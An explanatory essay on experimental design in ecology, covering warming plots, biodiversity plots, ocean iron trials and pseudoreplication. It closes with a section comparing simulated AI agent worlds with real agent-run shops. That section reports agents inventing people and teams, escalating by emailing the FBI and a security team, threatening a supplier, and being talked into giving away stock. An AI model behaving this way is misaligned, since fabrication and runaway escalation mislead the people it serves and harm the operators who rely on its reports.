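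Later work supports the suspicion about dry soil. In *How do climate change experiments alter plot-scale climate?*, Ettinger, Chuine and colleagues (2019) collected daily measurements from 15 warming experiments. Plots meant to receive the same warming often differed by a degree or more. In the five experiments where they could also analyse when buds opened, the estimated effect of temperature tripled once they accounted for drier soil. An error of that size would explain much of the fourfold gap for leaves. A good part of the gap for flowers would remain even if the correction applies to flowers, which it may not.

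The unit of measurement may also contribute. Suppose a bud opens after accumulating 200 degree-days, meaning the daily temperatures above freezing add up to 200. At a constant *T* degrees, this takes 200/*T* days.

| Temperature | Days until the bud opens | Advance per degree of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 40 | |
| 6 °C | 33.3 | 6.7 days |
| 9 °C | 22.2 | 4.4 days |

The bud follows the same rule however much it is heated, but the measured effect per degree is smaller with four degrees of warming than with one. Wolkovich, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) used this reasoning in *A simple explanation for declining temperature sensitivity with warming* to explain why the effect seems to weaken in long European records. It probably explains only a small part of the earlier gap, since the 2012 comparison found no link with the amount of warming.

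The plot experiments were right that warming generally makes plants leaf and flower earlier, but their estimates of how much earlier were unreliable. Much of the error seems to come from the heating method, so better-designed plots could reduce it. For example, an experimenter could water the heated plots to keep their soil as moist as that of the control plots, and see how much of the error disappears.

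### Plant diversity and productivity

Small plots have been a better guide to whether grasslands with more plant species produce more plant matter. In the BioDIV experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, ecologists sowed plots nine metres wide with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, picked at random from a list, and weeded out everything else. Tilman, Reich and colleagues (2001) reported in *Diversity and productivity in a long-term grassland experiment* that after seven years the plots with 16 species had 2.7 times the biomass of plots with one. The effect grew over time, so a short trial would have underestimated it.

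Critics objected that species don't join or disappear from natural communities at random. A meadow may lose species because a farmer fertilizes it, and the fertilizer also increases growth. Some sown mixtures are also unlike any found in nature, and a plot with a single weak species might make diversity seem more valuable than it is.

Jochum, Fischer and colleagues (2020) tested this objection in *The results of biodiversity–ecosystem functioning experiments are realistic*. They compared the plots of BioDIV and of the Jena Experiment in Germany with real grasslands in number of species, how closely the species were related, and traits such as height and leaf structure. The experiments covered almost the whole range of the real communities but also included combinations that did not occur in them. The researchers then removed the unrealistic plots and repeated the analysis. Of 12 relationships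 between diversity and a grassland function such as plant production, 10 did not differ significantly from those in the full data.

This is good evidence for the small plots because it tests the critics' specific complaint. If strange mixtures had produced the results, removing them should have changed most of the relationships. But removing plots also leaves less data, which makes a difference harder to detect. Jochum and colleagues also note that they did not show diversity has the same effects in real grasslands.

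The evidence on real ecosystems is mixed. In *Biodiversity effects in the wild are common and as strong as key drivers of productivity*, Duffy, Godwin and Cardinale (2017) examined 67 field studies of various ecosystems. After allowing for differences in the environment, they found that diversity affected biomass even more strongly than in experiments. In *Clarifying the effect of biodiversity on productivity in natural ecosystems*, Dee, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) followed the same plots over time in 43 grasslands and estimated that a 10 percent increase in the number of species reduced productivity by 2.4 percent. Additional common native species increased productivity, as in the experiments, but additional rare and non-native species, which experimenters sow few of, reduced it.

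The results from the sown plots therefore seem to be accurate for the species in them. A land manager who wants to know what happens when a meadow loses its common native plants can take them fairly seriously. They are a weaker guide to the loss of rare plants, even though the plots that resemble real meadows produce much the same results as the others.

### Iron and the algae of the open ocean

In large parts of the Pacific and Southern Oceans, the surface water has plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but few algae. The oceanographer John Martin suspected a lack of iron, which algae need in tiny amounts and which reaches the remote ocean mostly as dust. Testing this was difficult because ships and ordinary sampling equipment shed iron, so even a bottle with no added iron could contain enough to hide a shortage. Martin and Steve Fitzwater used extremely clean methods and reported in *Iron deficiency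 limits phytoplankton growth in the north-east Pacific subarctic* (1988) that adding a trace of iron to bottles of seawater made the algae grow much more over several days.

If iron made algae grow across the Southern Ocean as it had in the bottles, and the algae sank, they could carry enough carbon into the deep sea to cool the climate. Critics replied that the bottles left out too much. Karl Banse argued in *Does iron really limit phytoplankton production in the offshore subarctic Pacific?* (1990) that algae in the bottles without added iron had also multiplied at healthy rates. If so, algae might be scarce in the sea because small animals eat them, and a bottle that excludes most of these grazers would give a misleading answer. Carpenter made a similar complaint about flasks without fish.

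Oceanographers first tested the idea in the open sea in October 1993. They spread iron over 64 square kilometres of the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands, along with a harmless chemical tracer to find the same water again. *Testing the iron hypothesis in ecosystems of the equatorial Pacific Ocean* (Martin, Coale and colleagues, 1994) reports that the biomass of the algae doubled, chlorophyll tripled and photosynthesis quadrupled. The patch then slid beneath a layer of lighter water, which cut the test short. In 1995 the team returned and added iron three times over about a week, and chlorophyll rose more than twentyfold. Grazers were present in both trials and did not prevent the increase. This confirmed the finding from the bottle experiments that iron limits these algae.

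Researchers took longer to find out how much of the carbon sinks. Carbon that stays near the surface returns to the air within months or a few years, while carbon that sinks below about 1,000 metres usually stays down for centuries. A sealed bottle on a ship's deck contains no deep water, so bottle experiments could not have measured this. The early sea trials could not answer the question either, because the ships left too soon. In a trial south of Australia in 1999, researchers watched the patch for 13 days and detected no increase in sinking carbon. The bloom was still visible from space about six weeks after it began, and by then currents had stretched it into a ribbon about 150 kilometres long.

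Longer trials differed in how much of the bloom's carbon sank. Boyd, Law and colleagues (2004) followed a bloom in the Gulf of Alaska until it ended (*The decline and fate of an iron-induced subarctic phytoplankton bloom*). Bacteria and grazing animals accounted for more than half of the carbon lost from the surface water, and only a small part reached the researchers' traps below. Smetacek, Klaas and colleagues (2012) estimated that at least half of the bloom in a 2004 Southern Ocean trial sank far below 1,000 metres (*Deep carbon export from a Southern Ocean iron-fertilized diatom bloom*). That bloom was mostly diatoms, whose heavy glassy shells help them sink. In 2009 another team fertilized Southern Ocean water that had too little silicon for diatoms to build shells. Smaller algae grew instead, animals ate many of them, and the team found no increase in sinking.

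The amount of carbon that sinks therefore depends on which algae grow and what eats them, and both vary from place to place. Algae that use up nitrogen and phosphorus in one place may also leave less for algae downstream. A ship that follows one patch for a month cannot measure that loss, even if the patch covers several hundred square kilometres. Anyone selling iron fertilization as a way to remove carbon would need to measure it, because the loss could cancel part of the gain.

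### How the four predictions fared

| Question | Direction | Size | Duration and missing processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and tree growth | held for sweetgums and oaks; no significant growth or storage gain in eucalypts | smaller than in chambers, partly because the dose was smaller | gain shrank at Oak Ridge as nitrogen ran short |
| Warming and the start of spring | held on average, but not for every species | advance in plots far too small, especially for flowers | length of the experiments did not explain the gap |
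| Plant diversity and productivity | held in realistic plots; mixed evidence in nature | 10 of 12 relationships not significantly different | plots contain few rare or non-native species |
| Iron and ocean algae | held | large increases, but they varied between trials | bottles could not show how much carbon sinks |

Counting the rows would not show how often small experiments succeed. These cases became famous partly because the small and large results differed or because people argued about them. Researchers send ships to the Southern Ocean only to test bottle results that they find interesting. They also tend to drop ideas that fail in a bottle, so they rarely learn whether those ideas would have worked in the sea. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list many small-scale predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, choose some at random, and test those in the open.

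## Drawing conclusions from a single treated ecosystem

Most well-known lake and watershed experiments treated only one system. The main objection to such experiments is that something else that happened there around the same time may have caused the change. Suppose researchers add a pesticide to a lake in spring and its water fleas decline in summer. The pesticide may have killed them, but so might a disease or an unusually large number of young perch. A single coincidence can mislead researchers who treat one lake, but coincidence would be a very unlikely explanation if the water fleas declined in ten treated lakes and in none of ten untreated ones.

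### Pseudoreplication

Researchers who treat one lake have only one replicate of the treatment, even if they take hundreds of samples from that lake. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named the mistake of counting such samples as replicates pseudoreplication. Researchers make this mistake when they use a statistical test to claim a treatment effect even though they treated only one unit or their replicates were not independent.

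For example, suppose an ecologist fertilizes one lake and leaves a second alone. The fertilizer has no effect, but the treated lake has always been slightly greener, with an average of 5.5 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre compared with 5.0. Single samples vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If she takes 10 samples from each lake and compares them with a *t* test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, a typical result is *p* = 0.28, which is not significant. With 100 samples from each lake, a typical result is *p* = 0.0005. She can now be confident that the lakes differ, but they differed before she began, and she still has only one fertilized lake.

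Pseudoreplication also happens in experiments with small containers. Hurlbert imagines eight aquaria on a bench, with the insecticide DDT in the four on the left. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the other four for an afternoon, and the experimenter later concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis. Each treatment had four aquaria, but they were not independent replicates, because one accident affected a whole group. If the experimenter had mixed treated and untreated aquaria along the bench, the fumes would have reached some of each. Hurlbert examined 176 published experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27 percent of them, or 48 percent of those that used inferential statistics.

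He thought treating a single lake might be the best or only option when the system is very large or the expected effect is dramatic. He objected to using a statistical test to make a tentative conclusion look rigorous. Carpenter and colleagues similarly say that an unreplicated experiment becomes pseudoreplicated only when someone calculates an inappropriate statistic from it.

### Whether scale should come before replication

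Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argued that ecologists had become so worried about replication that they were choosing experiments too small or too short to answer their questions. When rival theories predict the same result at a small scale, extra replicates cannot distinguish them. He describes an experiment on voles in fenced plots, in which adding food and keeping out predators each increased vole numbers. This could mean that both food and predators limit the voles, or that predators alone do so in the long run, since extra food can still cause a temporary increase. More plots would have measured the increase more precisely without showing which explanation was right.

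Oksanen also argued that a theory's prediction applies to every lake of a certain kind, so a contrary result in any one of them can prove the theory wrong. He considered it normally an adequate test if a researcher randomly chose one of two lakes to treat and saw the predicted change only in that lake. Other teams could later repeat the experiment elsewhere, and a meta-analysis could combine the results. He made an exception for predicted effects so weak that ordinary variation could hide them or be mistaken for them.

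He expressed the remaining uncertainty in a formula. Let *p*ₛ be the probability that sampling error and random variation within the lakes would produce the observed difference, and *p*ₗ the probability that some local event other than the treatment would. The probability of seeing the difference without any treatment effect is then

*p*₀ = 1 − (1 − *p*ₛ)(1 − *p*ₗ)

If *p*ₛ is 0.01 and *p*ₗ is 0.2, *p*₀ is about 0.21. Taking enough samples to reduce *p*ₛ to 0.0001 only lowers *p*₀ to 0.20. Oksanen accepts that *p*ₗ has to come from biological knowledge of the site, because it can't be estimated by taking more samples.

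Three years later Hurlbert, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, replied that Oksanen's design is a very weak test. Two lakes are never identical, so with enough samples a researcher will almost always find a significant difference between them, even if the treatment does nothing. That difference will be in the predicted direction half the time, so a worthless theory has about a 50 percent chance of appearing to be confirmed. In a properly replicated test with the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance is 2.5 percent.

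Hurlbert also doubted that a meta-analysis could make up for weak experiments, because combining noisy estimates tends to give a noisy result. And he thought Oksanen's approach would waste some of the value of an expensive experiment. Measuring many extra variables in a treated lake costs relatively little, and some may change in ways nobody predicted, but those changes are inconclusive without replication.

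The 50 percent argument seems decisive against comparing two lakes only once, after the treatment, but it matters much less when the predicted change is enormous. For example, chance differences between neighbouring forests could hardly explain the surge of nitrate from the felled Watershed 2. Hurlbert himself says that some unreplicated experiments with dramatic effects have advanced science, and he points out that he never called the early reports on Watershed 2 and Lake 227 pseudoreplicated.

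Oksanen and Hurlbert therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Oksanen is right that replication cannot fix an experiment done at the wrong scale, as the bottle tests of nitrogen showed, and Hurlbert is right that a single treated lake is poor evidence of a subtle effect. The second limitation is serious because pollution often increases slowly. Carpenter (1990), in *Large-Scale Perturbations*, quotes Schindler's warning that it would be risky to predict the effects of slight, gradual disturbances from experiments with "sledgehammer blows".

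### Before and after, with a reference lake

Researchers can remove much of the weakness of a two-lake comparison by measuring both lakes before and after the treatment. Ecologists call this a before-after-control-impact design. The table shows invented chlorophyll measurements from eight dates, with the treatment between the fourth and fifth.

| Date | Treated lake | Reference lake | Difference |
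|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

A researcher who compared the lakes only after the treatment would estimate its effect as 5.5, the average of the last four differences. This includes the 1.5 by which the treated lake was already greener. If she had no reference lake, she would estimate 6, because the treated lake's average rose from 6.5 to 12.5. But the reference lake's average also rose, by 2, perhaps because of warmer weather. She can remove both errors by subtracting the average difference before the treatment (1.5) from the average difference after it (5.5), which gives 4.

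This calculation assumes that the average difference between the lakes would have stayed the same without the treatment. That may be false even if both lakes respond to the weather in the same way. If a warm year doubles the algae in two lakes that averaged 6.5 and 5, the difference grows from 1.5 to 3 without any treatment. Researchers often take logarithms first, so that a constant ratio between the lakes becomes a constant difference. Logarithms don't help if the treated lake is more sensitive to warm years than the reference lake. Researchers need several years of measurements from before the treatment to check whether it is.

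### Randomized intervention analysis

The difference between two lakes fluctuates from date to date, so a researcher also needs to know whether chance could easily produce a change of 4. In 1989 Carpenter and three co-authors proposed a method called randomized intervention analysis for this. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the reference lake's value from the treated lake's value on each date. Here this gives 1, 2, 1, 2 before the treatment and 5, 6, 5, 6 after.
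2. Subtract the average difference before the treatment from the average after it. The result is 5.5 − 1.5 = 4.
3. Reshuffle the eight differences among the dates, so that any four of them can fall before the treatment, and calculate the change in the average again.
4. Count how many arrangements give a change at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight differences fall before the treatment. Only two of them, the real arrangement and the reverse with all the high values first, give a change as large as 4. The *p* value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. If the timing of the treatment had nothing to do with the differences, and every order were equally likely, a change this large would occur about 3 percent of the time.

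With three dates before treatment and three after, there are only 20 arrangements, so *p* can never be below 0.10, however large the change. With twenty dates on each side, there are over 100 billion, so a computer tries a random selection of them rather than all of them.

The reshuffling avoids the assumption that measurements follow a bell curve, which lake data often violate. This seems to matter little in practice, since Carpenter reports that the method gave essentially the same conclusions as conventional *t* tests.

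A more serious problem is serial correlation, the tendency of measurements close together in time to be alike. A large generation of young fish might keep a lake unusually green for months, so ten samples from those months are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the differences in the example tend to stay high or low for two dates at a time. The researcher should then shuffle four pairs instead of eight single values. Only six arrangements are possible, and two are as extreme as the real one, so *p* rises to 0.33. If the differences stay high or low for four dates at a time, there are only two blocks to shuffle, and *p* is 1 because both arrangements are equally extreme.

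In a long record, a rough formula gives the number of independent measurements that would determine the average equally well. If each week's difference keeps a fraction *φ* of the previous week's departure from the average, *n* weekly measurements are worth about

*n* × (1 − *φ*) / (1 + *φ*)

independent ones. Sixty weeks of data are worth about 20 independent measurements if *φ* is 0.5, but only about 3 if *φ* is 0.9. Researchers can space their samples further apart or use a statistical model that includes the correlation. Neither approach can replace extra years of data if the lakes drift apart slowly by themselves.

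### From a change to its cause

Even a very small *p* value from this method shows only that the difference between the lakes changed at about the time of the treatment. In a replicated experiment, the researcher assigns treatments to many lakes at random, so an unrelated event is unlikely to affect most of the treated lakes and few of the others. Shuffling the dates of a single pair of lakes afterward doesn't guard against such an event.

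Carpenter gives the example of the statisticians George Box and George Tiao, who analysed monthly ozone readings from downtown Los Angeles for 1956 to 1972. During this period, a new freeway took traffic away from the city at the same time as a new law reduced the reactive hydrocarbons in petrol. Using a model that allowed for the seasons and for serial correlation, they found that ozone had fallen by more than eight times the standard error of their estimate, so chance was a very poor explanation. But no analysis of the readings could show how much of the fall was due to each change.

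Comparison with a reference lake cannot rule out that a change was caused by an event in the treated lake alone, or by a side effect of the treatment. Oksanen describes a side effect in one of his own experiments, which used steel netting to keep voles away from bilberry plants. Hoarfrost formed on the netting and kept out the snow, and all the bilberry twigs inside died. More plots with the same netting would have repeated the error. Hurlbert replies that researchers should handle side effects separately by adding controls for the procedure, such as netting with gaps large enough for voles to pass through.

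Ecologists therefore also use other evidence to decide whether the treatment caused a change. They can check whether larger doses had larger effects, whether similar treatments had similar effects elsewhere, and whether the expected intermediate steps occurred. Researchers found by checking these steps that the algae in the first Peter Lake experiment had increased for a different reason than predicted. Ecologists can also stop and restart a treatment, as researchers did in Lake 304, and see how the ecosystem responds.

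### How many lakes would be enough

If researchers can treat only one lake but have several untreated lakes for reference, they can compare the treated lake with all of them. Carpenter mentions comparing one treated lake with nine reference lakes. This gives better evidence of cause than a single pair, because the nine lakes show how much untreated lakes vary. However, it is much less sensitive than treating five of the ten. The table shows how large the observed difference between the groups must be, in standard deviations among similar lakes, for a *t* test to give *p* = 0.05.

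| Treated lakes | Reference lakes | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 |

To be statistically significant, the difference between groups has to be almost three times as large with two lakes in each group as with five. A researcher who treats two lakes and finds no significant difference has therefore learned very little, but readers may take the result as evidence that the treatment is harmless.

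In *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments*, Carpenter simulated food-web experiments to find out how much replication they need. He changed the amount of fish-eating fish and tested for an effect on photosynthesis. With five treated and five reference lakes, a tenfold change in their amount, sustained for at least three to five years, gave a significant result in over 80 percent of the simulated experiments. With only two or three lakes per group, or a modest change in the fish, the risk of missing a real effect was high.

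Few research groups can find ten similar lakes, change the fish populations in five of them tenfold and keep them that way for years. Even then, up to a fifth of such experiments would miss the effect. Carpenter concluded that it is often better to treat one lake, compare it with one reference lake, and repeat the experiment in other places, starting in different years.

Staggering the start dates helps separate the treatment's effect from the effects of a particular year. If three lakes receive the treatment in 1990, 1993 and 1996, and each changes soon after its own treatment, a single drought cannot explain all three changes. If all three had received it in 1990, something peculiar to that year might have altered how they responded. Hurlbert's doubts about meta-analysis still apply, because the pairs in a series may use different methods and each may give an imprecise estimate. Carpenter's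 design also requires completing the series, so researchers who publish one striking pair and never repeat it have carried out only the first part.

### Treating lakes differently on purpose

Carpenter and colleagues argued in 1998 that if three lakes are available for treatment, it can be more useful to treat them differently than to treat them all alike, as researchers normally would. By the time anyone pays for a whole-lake experiment, they wrote, there is usually little doubt that the lake will respond. It is harder to find out which of several explanations for the response is right.

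Their example is East Long Lake, the basin that turned brown after researchers installed a curtain. They wanted to know how three things affected its chlorophyll: the phosphorus they added, the dissolved organic matter that darkened the water, and the size of the grazing zooplankton. They wrote each explanation as a statistical model and compared it with a baseline that predicted each week's chlorophyll from the previous week's, plus random noise. For each model they calculated the likelihood, or how probable the observed data would be if the model were correct.

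When the researchers used only East Long Lake and its reference lake, no model was significantly better than the baseline. Phosphorus inputs had risen as much as 60-fold and dissolved organic matter threefold, and the grazers had changed greatly in size, yet they could not detect an effect of any of these changes because all three had happened together. The water darkened while they were adding phosphorus, and the darkening reduced the fish population, which let larger grazers take over. More lakes with the same curtain and fertilizer might have had the same problem.

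The researchers then added data from two other lakes that had received a similar range of phosphorus.

| Lake | Dissolved organic matter | Grazers |
|---|---|---|
| East Long | high | generally large |
| West Long | low | large |
| Peter | low | generally small |

Comparing Peter with West Long Lake helps isolate the effect of the grazers, and comparing East Long Lake with the other two helps isolate the effect of the dark water. Phosphorus varied over time in all three lakes. With the combined data, the best model included grazers, dark water, phosphorus and their interactions. Its likelihood was over a million times that of the baseline and over 20 times that of the next best model.

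A model with more terms always fits at least as well as a simpler one nested within it, so the researchers had to allow for the extra terms. The best model has seven more than the baseline. By the standard test, its likelihood must be over 1,100 times the baseline's for the improvement to be significant at the 5 percent level, and a ratio of a million is well above that.

This is a strong argument for planning contrasts between lakes, but it has a weakness that replication would reduce. Each combination in the table occurs in only one lake, so any other peculiarity of Peter Lake could look like an effect of small grazers. Comparing each lake with itself over time reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers also acknowledge that a model they did not test might fit better, and that much of the variation in chlorophyll remained unexplained. They still recommend real replication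 for subtle effects, such as those of some fishing rules.

Hurlbert accepts a related design in which no dose of the treatment is replicated. In his 2004 reply, he corrected the abstract of his 1984 paper, which had implied that any test of a treatment effect without replication is pseudoreplication. A researcher can give each of six lakes a different dose of phosphorus, fit a line through the six results, and use their scatter around it to estimate the random variation. If the true relationship is curved, the scatter will tend to overestimate that variation, which makes a false claim of an effect less likely.

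### Claims about a lake, about similar lakes and about a mechanism

Carpenter and colleagues trace much of the confusion over statistics to people not saying which claim they are testing. Testing whether a particular lake responded requires a good record of that lake and its reference lake. To test whether lakes in general respond, researchers must measure how much the response varies between lakes, and they cannot do that by taking more samples from one lake.

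| Design | This lake | Similar lakes | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treated and one reference lake, sampled only afterward | shows that the two lakes differ | no support | no support |
| The same two lakes, sampled before and after | shows a change relative to the reference; the cause needs other evidence | weak support | only if researchers also measure the intermediate steps |
| Several treated and several reference lakes, assigned at random | says little about any one lake | supports an average effect in lakes like these | shows that the treatment has an effect, but not how |
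| Several lakes treated differently | estimates the effect of each factor, if the model is right | some support across the conditions included | distinguishes between the explanations compared |

A replicated experiment may cover only a narrow group of lakes. If all ten of its lakes are small, northern and poor in nutrients, the result applies to lakes of that kind, and it helps the manager of a large, shallow lake in a farming region little more than a result from a single treated lake would. Carpenter therefore thinks ecologists learn more when another team repeats an important experiment in a different region than when the original team adds replicates nearby.

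A single ecosystem can sometimes provide good evidence about a mechanism if the rival explanations predict different results within it. In another of Carpenter's examples, researchers added a radioactively labelled pesticide to a pond and tracked it through the water, sediment and fish. He compared several models of how the pesticide moved, initially treating them as equally likely. Given the data, one model had a probability of 0.97, another had 0.03, and the rest were practically ruled out. Those probabilities apply only to the models he compared and to that pond. The pesticide might move differently in a pond with different fish or sediment.

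## Simulated agent worlds and open platforms: what each has shown

Simulated worlds of AI agents are much easier to replicate than lake experiments. A researcher can start the same world fifty times overnight, while an ecologist may need years to treat two lakes. But nobody can restart a real shop or social network from the same point, because its customers or users remember what happened last time.

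### How an AI agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or email, and running it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. An agent that runs a shop may go through thousands of these steps.

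The model can work only with text that fits in its context window, the amount it can take in at once. A long job produces more text than that, so developers usually let the agent save notes and read them later. If the agent writes down an error as a fact, it can keep acting on that error for weeks.

### Simulated towns, games and markets

In an influential early study, *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues ran 25 agents in a simulated town for two simulated days, all using a version of ChatGPT. Each agent kept a record of its experiences, periodically drew broader conclusions from it, and looked up relevant memories when planning. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents had information about the party, and 5 of the 12 that were invited turned up. Human judges also found the agents' interview answers more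 believable than those of agents without the full memory system. The study did not test whether this believable behaviour matched what people in a real town would do.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues tested whether language models can agree on a convention when nobody coordinates them. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked both to pick a name from a list, rewarding them only if the names matched. Each agent could see only its own recent games. The groups, including some running on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, still settled on a shared name.

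The researchers repeated some of these games 40 times, which let them look for preferences that a single run would not reveal. When the choice was between Q and M, the group settled on M in all 40 runs. With F and J, it settled on F in 24 of 40. The researchers count this as a bias too, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Individual preferences also explain some of the group's choices. When the list was the whole alphabet, individual agents already favoured A before they had played, and the group chose A too.

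Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and the researchers invented all the customer and business data. In tests with 100 customers and 300 businesses, the best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers only when the search tool worked perfectly. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. In a real market, businesses would probably notice this and compete to reply first, so customers could do worse than in the simulation. Alternatively, customers might complain and switch to another agent.

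A more recent simulation, TerraLingua, let agents leave written documents for later agents. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that information became more stable only when later agents read and reused these documents. When researchers encouraged creativity, the agents wrote more but put less effort into gathering resources, and their society became less stable. The researchers could change that instruction while keeping the rest of the world the same, so the instruction is a likely cause of these changes.

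### A simulated vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business and later helped run a real one. The two are similar enough to compare usefully, though they are not exactly matched.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find products, order them from wholesalers by email, set prices and instruct a helper agent to restock the machine. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies.

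A formula determined how much the simulated customers bought, so they could buy less but couldn't ask for a discount. For each product, a language model chose a normal price, normal daily sales, and how sharply sales should fall as the price rose. Suppose a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2, and each 1 percent increase in price cuts sales by 1.5 percent. At $2.40, which is 20 percent above normal, sales fall by 30 percent to 7 cans. The program then adjusted the sales figure for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of products, and added random noise.

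Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, running each five times for up to 2,000 messages per run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and four of the nine models finished with less on average than the $500 they started with.

Many of the failures began with a small mistake about time. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. It could have recovered by trying again later, but in one run, Claude declared the business closed and then emailed the FBI to report the $2 fee it was still being charged as a crime. A smaller Claude model threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention" over goods that had arrived. Nobody in the simulation could point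 out the mistake. When an agent stopped using its tools, it received only an automatic message telling it to continue.

A full memory does not seem to explain the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its own filled up. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

### The real shop

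Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, and staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. Anthropic later ran a second phase with newer models and more tools.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two |
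|---|---|---|---|
| Models | nine, from three companies | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Agents | one, with a helper | one | shopkeeper, "CEO" and merchandise designer |
| Repeats | five runs per model | one run | one run, with changes along the way |
| Customers | a formula | Anthropic staff in one office | Anthropic staff in three cities, then journalists |
| Outcome | large profits in some runs, failure in others | lost money | few loss-making weeks by the end |

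Agents in both the simulation and the real shop acted on false information. In the simulation, this information concerned deliveries, while in the shop, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Agents in both also set bad prices. In the simulation, GPT-4o mini sold more than the human but charged too little to make much profit, and in the shop, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they had cost.

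In both settings, small problems also escalated into strange behavior. Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. That escalation resembles the message to the FBI, although the episode in the shop lasted only about a day. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

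Other failures appeared only with real customers. Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. One employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, so an employee discount made little sense. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, an employee who wanted to name the CEO agent after a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name. Claudius then announced that the colleague was the actual CEO. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It was ready to sign a contract on future onion prices until an employee explained that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

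The simulated agents may well have had these weaknesses too, but the simulation could not have revealed them because its customers could not speak. An experimenter could test this by adding bargaining customers to the simulation and keeping the same model and tools. The published comparison can't isolate the effect of the customers, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not among the nine models in the original simulation and had different tools in the shop. The real shop was also only one run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five simulated runs ranged from a loss to a large profit, so another month in the same office might have gone quite differently.

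The failure over delivery times may be mostly an artifact of the simulation. It happened because the simulated goods tended to arrive after the agent's morning began, and real suppliers may not deliver on that schedule. The agent's more general weakness, abandoning a sensible plan after a small surprise, is more likely to matter in other settings.

### What improved in the second phase

By late 2025 the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and had given Claudius a record of what it had paid for each item. The company thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. This is plausible, but customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Because all this changed in the same months, the profit figures can't show how much each change contributed.

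The records are more informative about the CEO agent, which Anthropic introduced partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it started. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, and tripled the number of refunds. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have called the agent a success. The CEO agent ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so its similar weaknesses are not very surprising.

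Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Good results with one group of customers, even one that had spent months trying to trick the agent, did not guarantee good results with another.

Andon Labs saw similar problems on a larger scale. By August 2025 it had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, using six language models and serving over 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Several invented things to satisfy a questioner, such as a pricing team of four named people. Customers at each site tried to trick the agents every day, which helps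 find weaknesses but probably makes failures more frequent than in an ordinary office.

The real machines had one advantage over the simulation because people could correct the agents. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit from staff or friendly customers often corrected an agent's behavior. People in an open setting can therefore make an agent look worse by exploiting it or better by helping it.

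### Newer models, in simulation and in shops

Andon Labs revised the simulation using what it had learned from the real machines. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 over five runs, according to Futurism. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but it did not get this figure from people playing the game.

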